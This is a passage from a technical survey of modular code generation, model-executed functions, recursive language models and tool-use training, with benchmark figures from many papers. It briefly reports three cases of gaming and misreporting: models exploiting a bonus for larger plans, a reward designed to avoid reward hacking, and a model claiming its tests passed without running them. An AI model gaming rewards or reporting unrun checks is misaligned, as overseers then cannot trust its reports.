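The most developed version of the idea is Meta's *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, July 2026). It keeps Parsel's plan and search but uses reinforcement learning to make models better at both planning and implementing.

A model that writes a whole program sees each part before it writes the next. If D is the plan, Iᵢ is the code of function i, and π is the model's probability given the problem, then

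π(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = π(D) × π(I₁ | D) × π(I₂ | D, I₁) × … × π(Iₙ | D, I₁, …, Iₙ₋₁)

DecompRL makes every implementation depend on the plan alone:

π(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = π(D) × π(I₁ | D) × π(I₂ | D) × … × π(Iₙ | D)

When the model implements `add_condition`, it sees the problem and the descriptions of all the functions, but not the other functions' code, which it is prompted to assume works. This can cause mismatches. For example, if the plan doesn't fix the order in which `add_condition` returns its two numbers, one version may return them in the wrong order for `smallest`. But writing the functions separately also allows any version of one to be combined with any version of the others. With k versions of each of n functions, nk + 1 model calls produce up to kⁿ programs.

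If a model plans a program with 3 functions and writes 8 versions of each, it makes 25 calls, one for the plan and 24 for the functions, and the versions combine into 8³ = 512 programs. If the plan is sound and each version is independently right with probability 0.2, a given function has at least one right version with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. All three functions have a right version with probability (1 − 0.8⁸)³, or about 0.58, and in that case at least one of the 512 programs is correct.

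A whole program is correct only if all three functions are right, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The chance that 25 whole programs include a correct one is 1 − 0.992²⁵, or about 0.18, and it would take about 107 of them to reach 0.58. The 512 recombined programs are much less likely to include a correct one than 512 independent programs would be, because they share functions, and if all eight versions of one function are wrong, every combination fails.

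The advantage also depends on where the difficulty lies:

| Chance that a version is right | Share of plans that are sound | 25 whole programs | One plan, 8 versions of 3 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each function | all | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.032 | all | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 for each function | half | over 0.99 | 0.50 |

A whole program is as likely to be right in the middle row as in the top row, but nearly all the difficulty is in one function, so swapping the other two helps little. In the bottom row, the functions are easy and the main risk is a wrong plan. Writing 25 whole programs gives 25 chances to find a sound approach, while recombination gives only one because every combination follows the same plan.

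### How DecompRL trains the model

Training rewards only complete programs, so it has to work out how much each plan and function contributed. DecompRL does this by comparing many combinations.

The usual policy-gradient estimate would use k programs, with each version of a function in only one of them. DecompRL averages over all the combinations, or a random sample of them. Both estimates are right on average, but Decugis and colleagues prove that averaging over all combinations never gives a larger variance and usually gives a smaller one. For two functions, the variance of the reward splits into a part V₁ that comes from the choice of version for one function, a part V₂ that comes from the other, and a part V₁₂ that comes from how the two versions fit together. The variance of the average reward is then

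- one program per version: (V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂) / k
- all combinations: (V₁ + V₂) / k + V₁₂ / k²

In the three-function example, the variance of the estimated success rate falls from 0.00099 to 0.00015. The model writes nothing extra, but a computer has to run the tests on many more programs.

The training goal is also unusual. Maximising the average reward would favour safe solutions, whereas the method needs only one success among many combinations. Maximising the best reward has a different problem: a function would earn credit only if every success disappeared without it, which seldom happens among hundreds of programs. Decugis and colleagues use a compromise called logmeanexp:

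logmeanexp(r₁, …, r_N) = β × log((e^(r₁/β) + … + e^(r_N/β)) / N)

Here r₁ to r_N are the rewards of the N programs. A large β brings the result close to their average, and a small β brings it close to their maximum. With β = 0.07, which the researchers used for one of their models, a set of 512 programs scores 0 if none is correct, 0.56 if one is, 0.72 if ten are and 0.95 if half are. The first correct program raises the score the most, but additional ones still increase it.

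Each version of a function is credited using a leave-one-out baseline: its credit is the score of all the programs minus the score of the programs that don't contain it. Suppose two of the eight versions of each function are right, so that 8 of the 512 programs pass. Each version appears in 64 programs, so removing one leaves 448. If the removed version is right, 4 of the remaining programs pass, and its credit is about +0.04. If it is wrong, all 8 passing programs remain, and its credit is about −0.01. If a function has only one right version, no program passes without it, and that version's credit rises to about +0.66. Training therefore reinforces a version most strongly when it is the only right one for its function. Plans get credit in the same way, by comparison with the programs built from other plans.

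The researchers keep two copies of the model, one to write plans and one to write implementations. They train the first for 30,000 steps while the second stays fixed, then train the second for another 30,000. For each problem, they generate 8 plans with at most 6 functions each and 8 versions of every function, then test 512 randomly chosen combinations. When they trained both copies at once, the outputs lost their variety. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, skipping the implementation training did not reduce accuracy, which fits Parsel's finding that planning is the weak point.

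### Results at small and large budgets

Decugis and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. They compared DecompRL with GRPO and with "pass@8 training", which rewards success within a group of eight attempts. The table gives the share of problems solved at each budget of generated tokens per problem:

| Tokens per problem | Untrained model | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
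|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

DecompRL is far behind at 5,000 tokens and overtakes the other methods somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000. It starts behind mainly because each attempt uses more tokens. A plan with eight versions of every function takes about 4,000 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model writes a whole program in about 545. (The 0.18 at 1,000 tokens is presumably also the score of one full attempt.) So 5,000 tokens are enough for nine whole programs but only one plan, and many problems are easy enough for one of nine programs to be right. At 500,000 tokens, there is room for about 920 whole programs or 125 plans with up to 4,096 tested combinations each.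 By then the methods do about equally well on the easy problems, and recombination solves some of the hard ones.

The lead at the top is a modest two points over pass@8 training, or about six problems. The table also favours DecompRL by counting only tokens and not the computation needed to test programs. At 500,000 tokens, DecompRL may test as many as half a million programs per problem, compared with fewer than a thousand for GRPO.

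The turning point can come much later for another model. With Llama 3.1 8B, each DecompRL attempt took about 10,500 tokens, and ten attempts solved 14.5% of the validation problems in CodeContests, another set of competition problems. With the same number of tokens, the untrained model solved 26.6% by writing whole programs. Decugis and colleagues see DecompRL as a way to find solutions to hard problems that can then be used to train a model that writes whole programs. They don't recommend it as a general replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning.

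### Why the method needs cheap tests and clean divisions

DecompRL reduces the time spent generating programs but not the time spent testing them. To produce 512 programs for one problem, it generates about 4,000 tokens, while ordinary sampling generates 198,000. In the researchers' breakdown, this cuts generation time from 2,100 seconds to 42, but running the tests takes 11,878 seconds either way, so total time falls by only 15%. With the work spread over many processors, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 times, depending on whether generation or testing was the bottleneck. If each test needed a person or an hour of simulation, recombining functions would barely reduce the total time.

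The tests must also be strict. If one wrong program in 10,000 passed by luck, half a million candidates would include about 50 of them. A language model is a poor substitute for tests. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to judge individual functions. It rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed the tests, but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed.

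A problem divides cleanly when a short description of each function contains everything the other functions depend on. Decugis and colleagues tested this on 20 plans that had produced at least one correct program. In 17 of them, a combination of functions passed exactly when each of its functions appeared in some passing program. Across all 20 plans, this rule wrongly predicted success for 34 of 893 combinations. Mismatches between functions were therefore rare, at least in plans that had produced a correct program.

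Nechnech and colleagues took correct modular programs, emptied the function bodies and had small code models fill them in. In the programs that then failed, they replaced the functions that had failed their own tests with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, while replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired only 1.2%. Most faults were therefore in particular functions, but every plan came from a known solution, and a model facing a new problem may start from a plan that doesn't work.

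Even after training, models don't always divide problems usefully. Decugis and colleagues show a plan that uses six functions for a task that needs one or two lines of code, finding the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in its binary form. One of the six is a placeholder, and another counts binary digits for no evident purpose. Writing more versions of an unused function increases the number of combinations but not the number of different programs. Training also reduces the number of functions per plan, because each additional function is another chance to fail. If plans shrank to one function, DecompRL would be the same as ordinary program writing. The researchers tried a bonus for larger plans, but the models learned to exploit it.

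### Whether modular code helps by itself

Some researchers have claimed that models benefit simply from being shown modular code. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023) used a language model to rename the variables in training programs, split the code into functions and add plans. Models trained on the rewritten programs wrote more accurate code. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* that such rewriting can change much more than modularity.

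To separate the effects, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite programs without functions as modular ones. They then removed the functions by hand, pasting each body into the place that called it, and left everything else as GPT-3.5 had written it. They also collected human-written solutions with and without functions. Each model saw two example programs of one kind before it solved problems from CodeContests. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts:

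| Model | Human-written, modular | Human-written, no functions | Rewritten, modular | Rewritten, functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 1.98 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 4.35 |
| Code Llama 34B | 4.11 | 5.83 | 3.39 | 5.61 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 5.30 | 7.15 | 8.02 | 8.19 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 6.79 | 8.87 | 9.38 | 8.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.07 | 15.35 | 14.29 | 14.40 |

Every model did better with human-written examples that had no functions than with modular ones. In the hand-edited pairs, removing the functions helped four of the five models, though two of them only very slightly. On APPS, modular rewrites scored slightly higher, 13.5% to 12.6% for DeepSeekCoder 6.7B. Fine-tuning that model on human-written solutions gave 6.1% on CodeContests with modular code and 8.7% without functions. The hand-edited pairs are better evidence than the human-written sets, which different people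 wrote and which may therefore differ in other ways. The pairs show no consistent benefit from modularity. However, the models tested had low scores, and larger models may behave differently.

Kang and colleagues studied modular code only as something for models to imitate, and did not test or swap the functions separately. Their results are therefore compatible with DecompRL's. Before reinforcement learning, writing in modules lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 14.0% to 11.0%, much as modular prompting had lowered GPT-3.5's in CodeChain. Writing modular code seems to lower accuracy at first, but a method can recover the loss by using the functions separately.

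Testing functions separately during training has so far brought small gains. Nechnech and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on programs labelled as passing or failing. Adding labels for each function raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 11.6% to 12.7% but made no difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

The most favourable results for modular prompting come from Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Modularization is Better*. They had models write a plan with three levels of detail before the code. GPT-4o-mini solved 92.1% of HumanEval this way, compared with 87.8% with a chain of thought. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, it solved 73.9% rather than 61.2%. But these problems are short, and in one of the paper's examples the model writes a separate function just to divide the result by a number. When Pan and Zhang removed the modular steps from the prompt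 to test their effect, DeepSeek-R1's score on HumanEval fell from 95.1% to 58.5%, yet it scored 93.3% with no special prompt. The altered prompt itself apparently lowered the score, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the modules had helped.

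## Functions that the model carries out itself

Some functions are easy to describe but hard to program. Nobody can write a few lines of Python that reliably detect sarcasm, for example, but a language model can often recognise it. Several methods therefore organise a solution as function calls and have the model work out some or all of the results. (Simulated programs of thought do this too, but for code that an interpreter could have run.)

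The methods differ in how far they separate the functions from each other. A function can have its own instructions, output format and context (the text the model reads while producing the result). The functions usually share weights, so a weakness of the model can show up in any of them.

### Reasoning as a trace of function calls

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, rewrote chains of thought as records of function calls. Their prompt gives each function's name, input and output types, and a short description, but no code. It also contains traces that list the calls and results for a few worked examples. The model then writes a similar trace for a new problem in one response, without an interpreter. To judge whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, it writes that `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returned "soccer" and `sport_for('scored a touchdown')` returned "NFL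 football and rugby". It then writes that `consistent_sports`, given these two results, returned False.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 3 averaged 86.4% with traces and 85.5% with ordinary chains of thought. On a subset of six tasks, four of the five open models scored 9 to 13 points lower with traces. The format therefore does little to improve accuracy, but it makes errors easier to locate. In 22% of the wrong traces, the error was in how the steps fitted together. In one, `sport_for` returned "soccer" but the model passed "rugby" to the next function.

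A trace gives each function its own description and output format, but the model still reads everything it has written so far. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output yᵢ depends only on its function fᵢ and inputs xᵢ:

P(yᵢ | fᵢ, xᵢ) = P(yᵢ | f₁, …, fᵢ, x₁, …, xᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Nothing in a trace forces a step to use only its stated input, whereas DecompRL hides the code of the other functions from the model. When the researchers removed one of the two inputs of `consistent_sports`, accuracy on the sports task did not fall (97.4% before, 98.4% after), because the model could find the missing sport elsewhere in the trace. They then ran this step in a separate call with only its stated input, put the result into the trace and had the model continue. The result matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model had often added another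 `consistent_sports` call and got that one right.

Most steps in the language tasks seemed to be modular. Of the 25 steps the researchers tested, only three led to significantly different traces when run separately. But running a step separately can lower accuracy. For 16 steps whose results a program could check, mostly in algorithmic tasks, the model was right 97.5% of the time within a trace and 91.0% in separate calls.

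### Chain of Code

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, divided the work between the model and an interpreter. The model first writes a program, which may call functions that don't exist:

```python
objects = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "plum": 3}
answer = 0
for item in objects:
    fruit = is_fruit(item)
    if fruit:
        answer += objects[item]
```

Python runs the program line by line until it fails at `is_fruit(item)`, which is undefined. The model then reads the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and predicts the variables' new values. Python continues from there and arrives at 4. The method separates exact calculation from judgement, but it doesn't isolate the model's part, since the model reads the whole history of the program.

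With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Chain of Code scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 72% for chain of thought. Running the programs with Python alone scored 48%, because Python fails on any program with an undefined function. Running them with the model alone scored 57%, or 63% if the model wrote out the variables after each step. Chain of Code therefore needed both Python and the model, but its gain over chain of thought came from algorithmic tasks. On language tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

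The worked examples also contributed. Each prompt contained three solved problems from the same task, and in some tasks the same program solved every question once the inputs were changed, so the model mainly had to copy it. With examples from other tasks, Chain of Code scored 61% and chain of thought scored 55%. A version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 47% with either method.

### Cognitive tools

In *Chain of Code*, the model reads the program's history whenever it carries out a function itself. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave each function its own context. Their four tools analyse the question, recall similar solved problems, examine a proposed answer, and find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Each tool has its own instructions and expected form of output. When the model calls a tool, a program pauses the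 model's response and runs the same model, with the same weights, on that tool's instructions and inputs. The program then adds the result to the main text, and the model continues.

The tools raised Llama 3.3 70B's average on three sets of mathematics problems from 34.4% to 51.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 42.7% to 45.1%. GPT-4.1 went from 26.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it answered five more correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.6%.

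Ebouky and colleagues tested whether separate calls matter by comparing the tools with a single prompt that lists eight reasoning steps. On 50 mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.0% with the tools, 66.0% with the single prompt and 52.8% with neither. But the tools also gave the model more calls and access to Python, which the other two conditions lacked.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Reasoning in words, it got a remainder wrong and answered 3. With the tools available, it wrote a short Python program, which returned the correct answer, 21. It then called the tool for examining answers, which the same model carries out. The model wrote four tests and reported that the program passed them all. It had predicted these results without running the tests, though the program would in fact have passed all four.

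### Training one model for several roles

Cognitive tools rely on roles that the model can already play. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) describes a way to train the model in such roles. A controller is a program that determines which prompts the model receives, in what order, and what happens to the results. In the self-refine controller, for example, the model solves a problem, criticises the solution and revises it, up to twice. In debate, it plays three debaters and then a judge. Each role has its own instructions and fields to fill in, such as "feedback" and "correct" for the critic. The input to each role depends on the controller.

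Each training step picks one of six controllers and one problem at random, runs the controller on the problem several times and applies a version of GRPO. Every response in a run gets credit based on whether the final answer was correct, with small penalties for badly formed output. All the roles share one set of weights, so an update that improves the critic also changes the solver.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 2,048 GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that it solved under different controllers:

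| Training | Chain of thought | Self-refine | Debate | Three controllers with new roles (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 58.1 |
| Chain of thought only | 75.7 | 57.7 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Self-refine only | 26.1 | 58.2 | 35.0 | 53.5 |
| Debate only | 40.9 | 59.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| All six controllers | 76.5 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The untrained model probably scored only 16.8% because it had more trouble with the output format than with the mathematics, since it solved over half the problems under other controllers. Training on self-refine or debate alone did little to fix the format problem. Training on all six controllers worked best in every column, but its lead over plain chain-of-thought training was 3.3 points or less except in the self-refine column. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to solve problems in words and fill in the right fields.

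### Recursive language models

In the methods so far, the model requests calls one at a time or a fixed controller makes them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had the model write code that calls a model. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and tells the main model only its length, its first few words and how to access the rest. The main model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and pass them to further calls:

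```python
labels = []
for line in context.split("\n"):
    labels.append(llm_query("What kind of answer does this ask for? " + line))
```

Python runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The main model receives only a shortened printout, writes more code if necessary and finishes by setting a variable to the answer. Three lines of code can therefore start thousands of model calls, each with only the text passed to it in its context.

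Zhang and colleagues varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0 the model has the Python session but can't make further calls. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can call other recursive models. The table gives scores and average costs per task for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the further calls:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
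|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

CodeQA has questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions about facts scattered over 1,000 documents, which together are far too long for GPT-5 to read at once. On both, storing the text in a variable produced most of the gain, and further model calls added only a few points. These calls mattered much more on OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every line, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it has to consider nearly every pair of entries. Python can't classify the lines by meaning,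 so without further calls the model has to read them itself or use rules such as keyword matching.

Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on CodeQA fell from 66.0% at depth 0 to 56.0% at depth 1 and 44.0% at depth 3, though its score on BrowseComp-Plus improved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to further calls as recursion deepens. Separate contexts do not prevent mistakes that every copy of the model tends to make.

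The model also has to divide the problem sensibly. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When given hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, found a similar mix of gains and losses. In its tests, recursion at depth 1 raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0.0% to 42.1%. But on a simple search for one fact in a long text, recursion cut accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per problem from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each condition had only 20 problems and one run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

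### Modularity or extra computation

Chain of Code and cognitive tools both use more computation than the methods they beat, and neither comparison corrects for it. A fairer baseline for cognitive tools would give the plain model Python and the same number of tokens, which it could perhaps use for several attempts and a vote. Cohen and Cohen found a gain of less than one point in a more even comparison, where traces and chains of thought both take one model call, although their lengths can differ.

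In the controller study, dividing the work between a solver and a critic was less accurate than repeating the solver for roughly the same number of calls. With the weights trained on all six controllers, one chain of thought solved 76.5% of the GSM8K problems, and a vote over five chains solved 76.7%. Self-refine, which uses a solver and a critic and makes up to five calls, solved 66.1%, perhaps because the critic led the model to abandon correct answers. A controller that first chose a role for the solver solved 78.8% with two calls.

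The costs in the table show that higher spending can't fully explain the higher scores of recursive language models. On OOLONG-Pairs, allowing further calls raised the score by 14 points and halved the cost. But price is an imperfect measure of computation, because GPT-5-mini costs less per token than GPT-5. Counting model calls is also imperfect, because it leaves out computation done in ordinary code. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares agents on a fixed budget of model calls and reports that recursive language models often solved the task in plain Python, which didn't count toward the budget. Most of its comparisons replace the Python session with a workspace that can handle text but not compute.

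*Context Language Models* (2026) measures computation more directly, by counting arithmetic operations. It compares several ways of managing long contexts, including recursive language models, all using Qwen3.6-27B. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, summarisation was the strongest existing method, so recursion is not always the best use of computation.

Newer systems have larger reported gains but change more at once. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) replaced the further calls with complete agents that have their own files and tools. This system scored 81.4% on a version of OOLONG, compared with 71.8% for the coding agent Codex. Both used GPT-5, so a better model can't explain the difference, but more computation might. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised a score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5% with a system that also stores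 memories and skills and lets agents send each other messages.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of separate contexts. It uses the design from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), in which a model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. Two copies of a small six-layer network learned to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. Both trained on the same solutions, with the same correct next tokens. One copy read the whole solution so far, as in a chain of thought, while the recursive copy read only the current subproblem. It had no extra steps and less text to read, so extra computation can't explain any advantage it has.

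Both copies were almost perfect on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the longest length in training. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive copy scored 99.3% and the chain-of-thought copy 24.5%. On solutions more than five times that length, the recursive copy scored 76.4% and the chain-of-thought copy 9.7%, which is about what guessing a digit would give.

Yang and colleagues explain this with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n training examples, and the correct rule takes L bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

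(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For L = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. A model that reads everything can also learn to ignore text outside the current subproblem, and the researchers prove that doing so lengthens the rule by at most a constant factor plus a constant. Separate contexts therefore offer little advantage on familiar kinds of problems. But the bound doesn't cover new kinds of problems, and a model that reads everything may find a shorter rule that works only on the training data.

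To check for such shortcuts, the researchers built training problems in which a value deep inside the solution always equalled the final answer. They tested both copies on problems where the two differed. The chain-of-thought copy gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive copy, which couldn't see the value, was right 87.3% of the time.

These were small networks, and each subproblem contained everything needed to solve it. Cohen and Cohen's functions did not always meet that condition, which may be one reason running them separately lowered accuracy.

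## How models are trained to call existing tools

A model with access to tools has to decide whether to call one, which one to call, what arguments to give it, and what to do with the result. Suppose a model can call a search engine and the function `smallest` from the remainder problem. It has to recognise that `smallest` fits the problem, pass the remainders and moduli as two lists in the right order, and use the number the function returns. If it gets an error message instead, it has to find the fault and try again.

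Training methods differ in the signal they use to teach these decisions. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

### Calls that make text easier to predict

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, create its own training examples from ordinary web text. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. A few handwritten examples in the prompt showed GPT-J how to add tool calls to a text. A program then found the places where GPT-J was most likely to start a call, had it write several candidate calls there, and ran them.

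The researchers kept a call only if its result helped GPT-J predict the text that followed. They measured this with a loss L, which is a weighted average of −log p over the next five tokens. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and nearer tokens count more. A call stayed in the text if

min(L with no call, L with the call but no result) − L with the call and its result ≥ τ

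where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. A difference of 1 means that the result made the next few tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average. The criterion includes the call without its result because the wording of a call can itself give away what comes next.

A question asking for the length of the Nile scored 2.08 in a sentence about that length, while a call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02 in a sentence containing "85 patients (23%)". The filter made some mistakes. For example, a search for "Fast train success", based on a web page's headline, scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a pop single.

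The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts containing the remaining calls. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, its score rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, scored 14.0%. The fine-tuned model scored 14.8% without calls, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

The model learned less about when to make a call. In the main tests, a program made it start a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens. Under this rule, the model made a call on every question in a set of web questions and had an accuracy of 26.3%. When a call started only if that token was the most likely, the model made calls on 8.5% of the questions and its accuracy was 19.3%.

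The method also produced each call independently, so the training texts never showed one tool's output used as input to another. Useful calls were rare for some tools, and Schick and colleagues got only a few thousand calculator examples from more than a million documents.

### Examples from stronger models

A stronger model can write training examples that include several tool calls in a row and recoveries from errors. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made such examples from existing chains of thought by prompting a model to replace calculations written out in words with code and its output. They discarded examples that ended in wrong answers. After fine-tuning on the rest, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 40.9% of the AIME 2024 problems with Python, up from 26.7%.

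Imitation is less reliable when the tools change. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on successful solutions from DeepSeek-V3.1. The fine-tuned model's score rose from 43.4% to 53.8% on StableToolBench, which resembles the training data. On two benchmarks from outside the training data, its score rose from 16.7% to 27.4% on ToolHop, which requires chains of calls, but fell from 69% to 65% on TMDB, which tests calls to a film database.

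### Rewards for the final answer

With reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own calls and gets a reward if they lead to a correct answer. Feng and colleagues used this as a second stage after imitation. Their model could run Python code while reasoning and see any error messages. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the PPO algorithm used these rewards to update the model's weights. They gave no extra reward for code that ran successfully, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

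After 400 training steps with Python, the 32B model solved 67.0% of the AIME 2024 problems and 49.3% of those from 2025. When trained to reason only in words, also starting with imitation, the same model scored 40.0% and 36.7% after 1,080 steps. By the end of training, the model with Python used code in about 98% of its responses and wrote it earlier than it had at first. Average response length fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model also learned to repair its code, although the researchers had not included examples meant to teach this. In one response, the code failed because the function `greedy` was undefined, and the model rewrote the program with the missing definition.

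*Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) used a wider range of tools, including web search, file readers and an image analyser, which the model called by writing Python. It skipped the imitation stage and trained the model on about 1,300 questions. Many answers were too open-ended for a simple check, so a 3-billion-parameter model graded each one 1, 0.5 or 0. The reward also included up to 0.3 for code that Python could parse and up to 0.3 for code that ran. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions about documents and the web, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 10.3% to 19.4% and the 14B version from 15.2% to 26.7%.

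Much of this gain depended on the choice of questions. With plain GRPO on unfiltered questions, the 7B model scored 9.1%, which is two fewer correct answers out of 165 than before training. Keeping only questions that the model got right in 20% to 80% of its attempts raised the score to 16.4%, and adding the rewards for code raised it to 18.8%. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no training signal. The rewards for code probably help because they can differ between attempts that all end in wrong answers.

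### Which tokens the update changes

An attempt with tool calls contains some tokens that the model wrote and others that came from the tool. Response masking leaves the tool's tokens out of the update. In simplified form, token t of attempt i contributes

mₜ × Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yₜ | all the text before yₜ)

to the change in the weights. The last factor is the direction that makes the token more probable, Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage, and mₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the tool returned it.

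Suppose a model makes four attempts at the remainder problem with `smallest` available, and two are correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, as in the earlier example where half the attempts were correct.

| Attempt | Written by the model | Returned by the tool | Final answer | The model's tokens become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `smallest([2, 3, 2], [3, 5, 7])` | 23 | 23 | more probable |
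| 2 | `smallest(2, 3, 2, 3, 5, 7)`, then the call from attempt 1 | an error message, then 23 | 23 | more probable |
| 3 | reasoning in words, with no call | nothing | 44 | less probable |
| 4 | the call from attempt 1 | 23 | 128 | less probable |

Every token that the model wrote in attempt 2 gains probability, including the faulty first call. In attempt 4, the model made a correct call but then added 105 to the result, giving 128, which leaves the right remainders but is not the smallest number that does. Every token it wrote in that attempt therefore loses probability, including the correct call. A single group can shift the probability of a call in the wrong direction, but over many groups, good calls should gain probability because they appear more often in successful attempts.

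The update doesn't directly make the tool's output, 23, more or less probable. But the number stays in the text, so the model still learns what to write after seeing it. Without masking, attempts 1 and 2 would also train the model to predict the output and the error message, and attempt 4 would make the correct output less probable. Long outputs, such as pages of search results, could also outweigh the model's own tokens in the update. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that masking made training much less likely to collapse.

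### Hints for models that already reason at length

Reinforcement learning with Python seems to help less when a model has already been trained in long reasoning. When Feng and colleagues applied their method to a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek R1, it scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues list 72.9% and 59.0% for the same model without this training or Python.

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 used code on only about half of a set of 100 problems, even when they asked it to. They then began its reasoning with a sentence that proposed solving the problem with several Python calls. This raised the share to 90%, but the model still used Python inefficiently. It often did a long calculation in words before writing code, then checked Python's output by hand.

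To correct these habits, the researchers edited solutions to 30 competition problems. They inserted a hint to use Python when the model began a tedious calculation, and when it began to recheck a result, they inserted a reminder that Python's arithmetic was reliable. Fine-tuning the distilled 32B model on these 30 solutions barely changed its average over five mathematics sets, from 77.5% to 77.8%, but cut the number of tokens by about 30%. The researchers then had the model solve 820 more problems and removed solutions with wrong answers or the old habits. Fine-tuning the distilled model again on the remaining solutions and the original 30 raised its average to 81.3%.

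The simpler method, fine-tuning on 800 solutions that had only the opening hint, was just as accurate, with an average of 81.8%. The main benefit of the edited solutions was that the model trained with them used 40 to 50% fewer tokens on AIME 2024.

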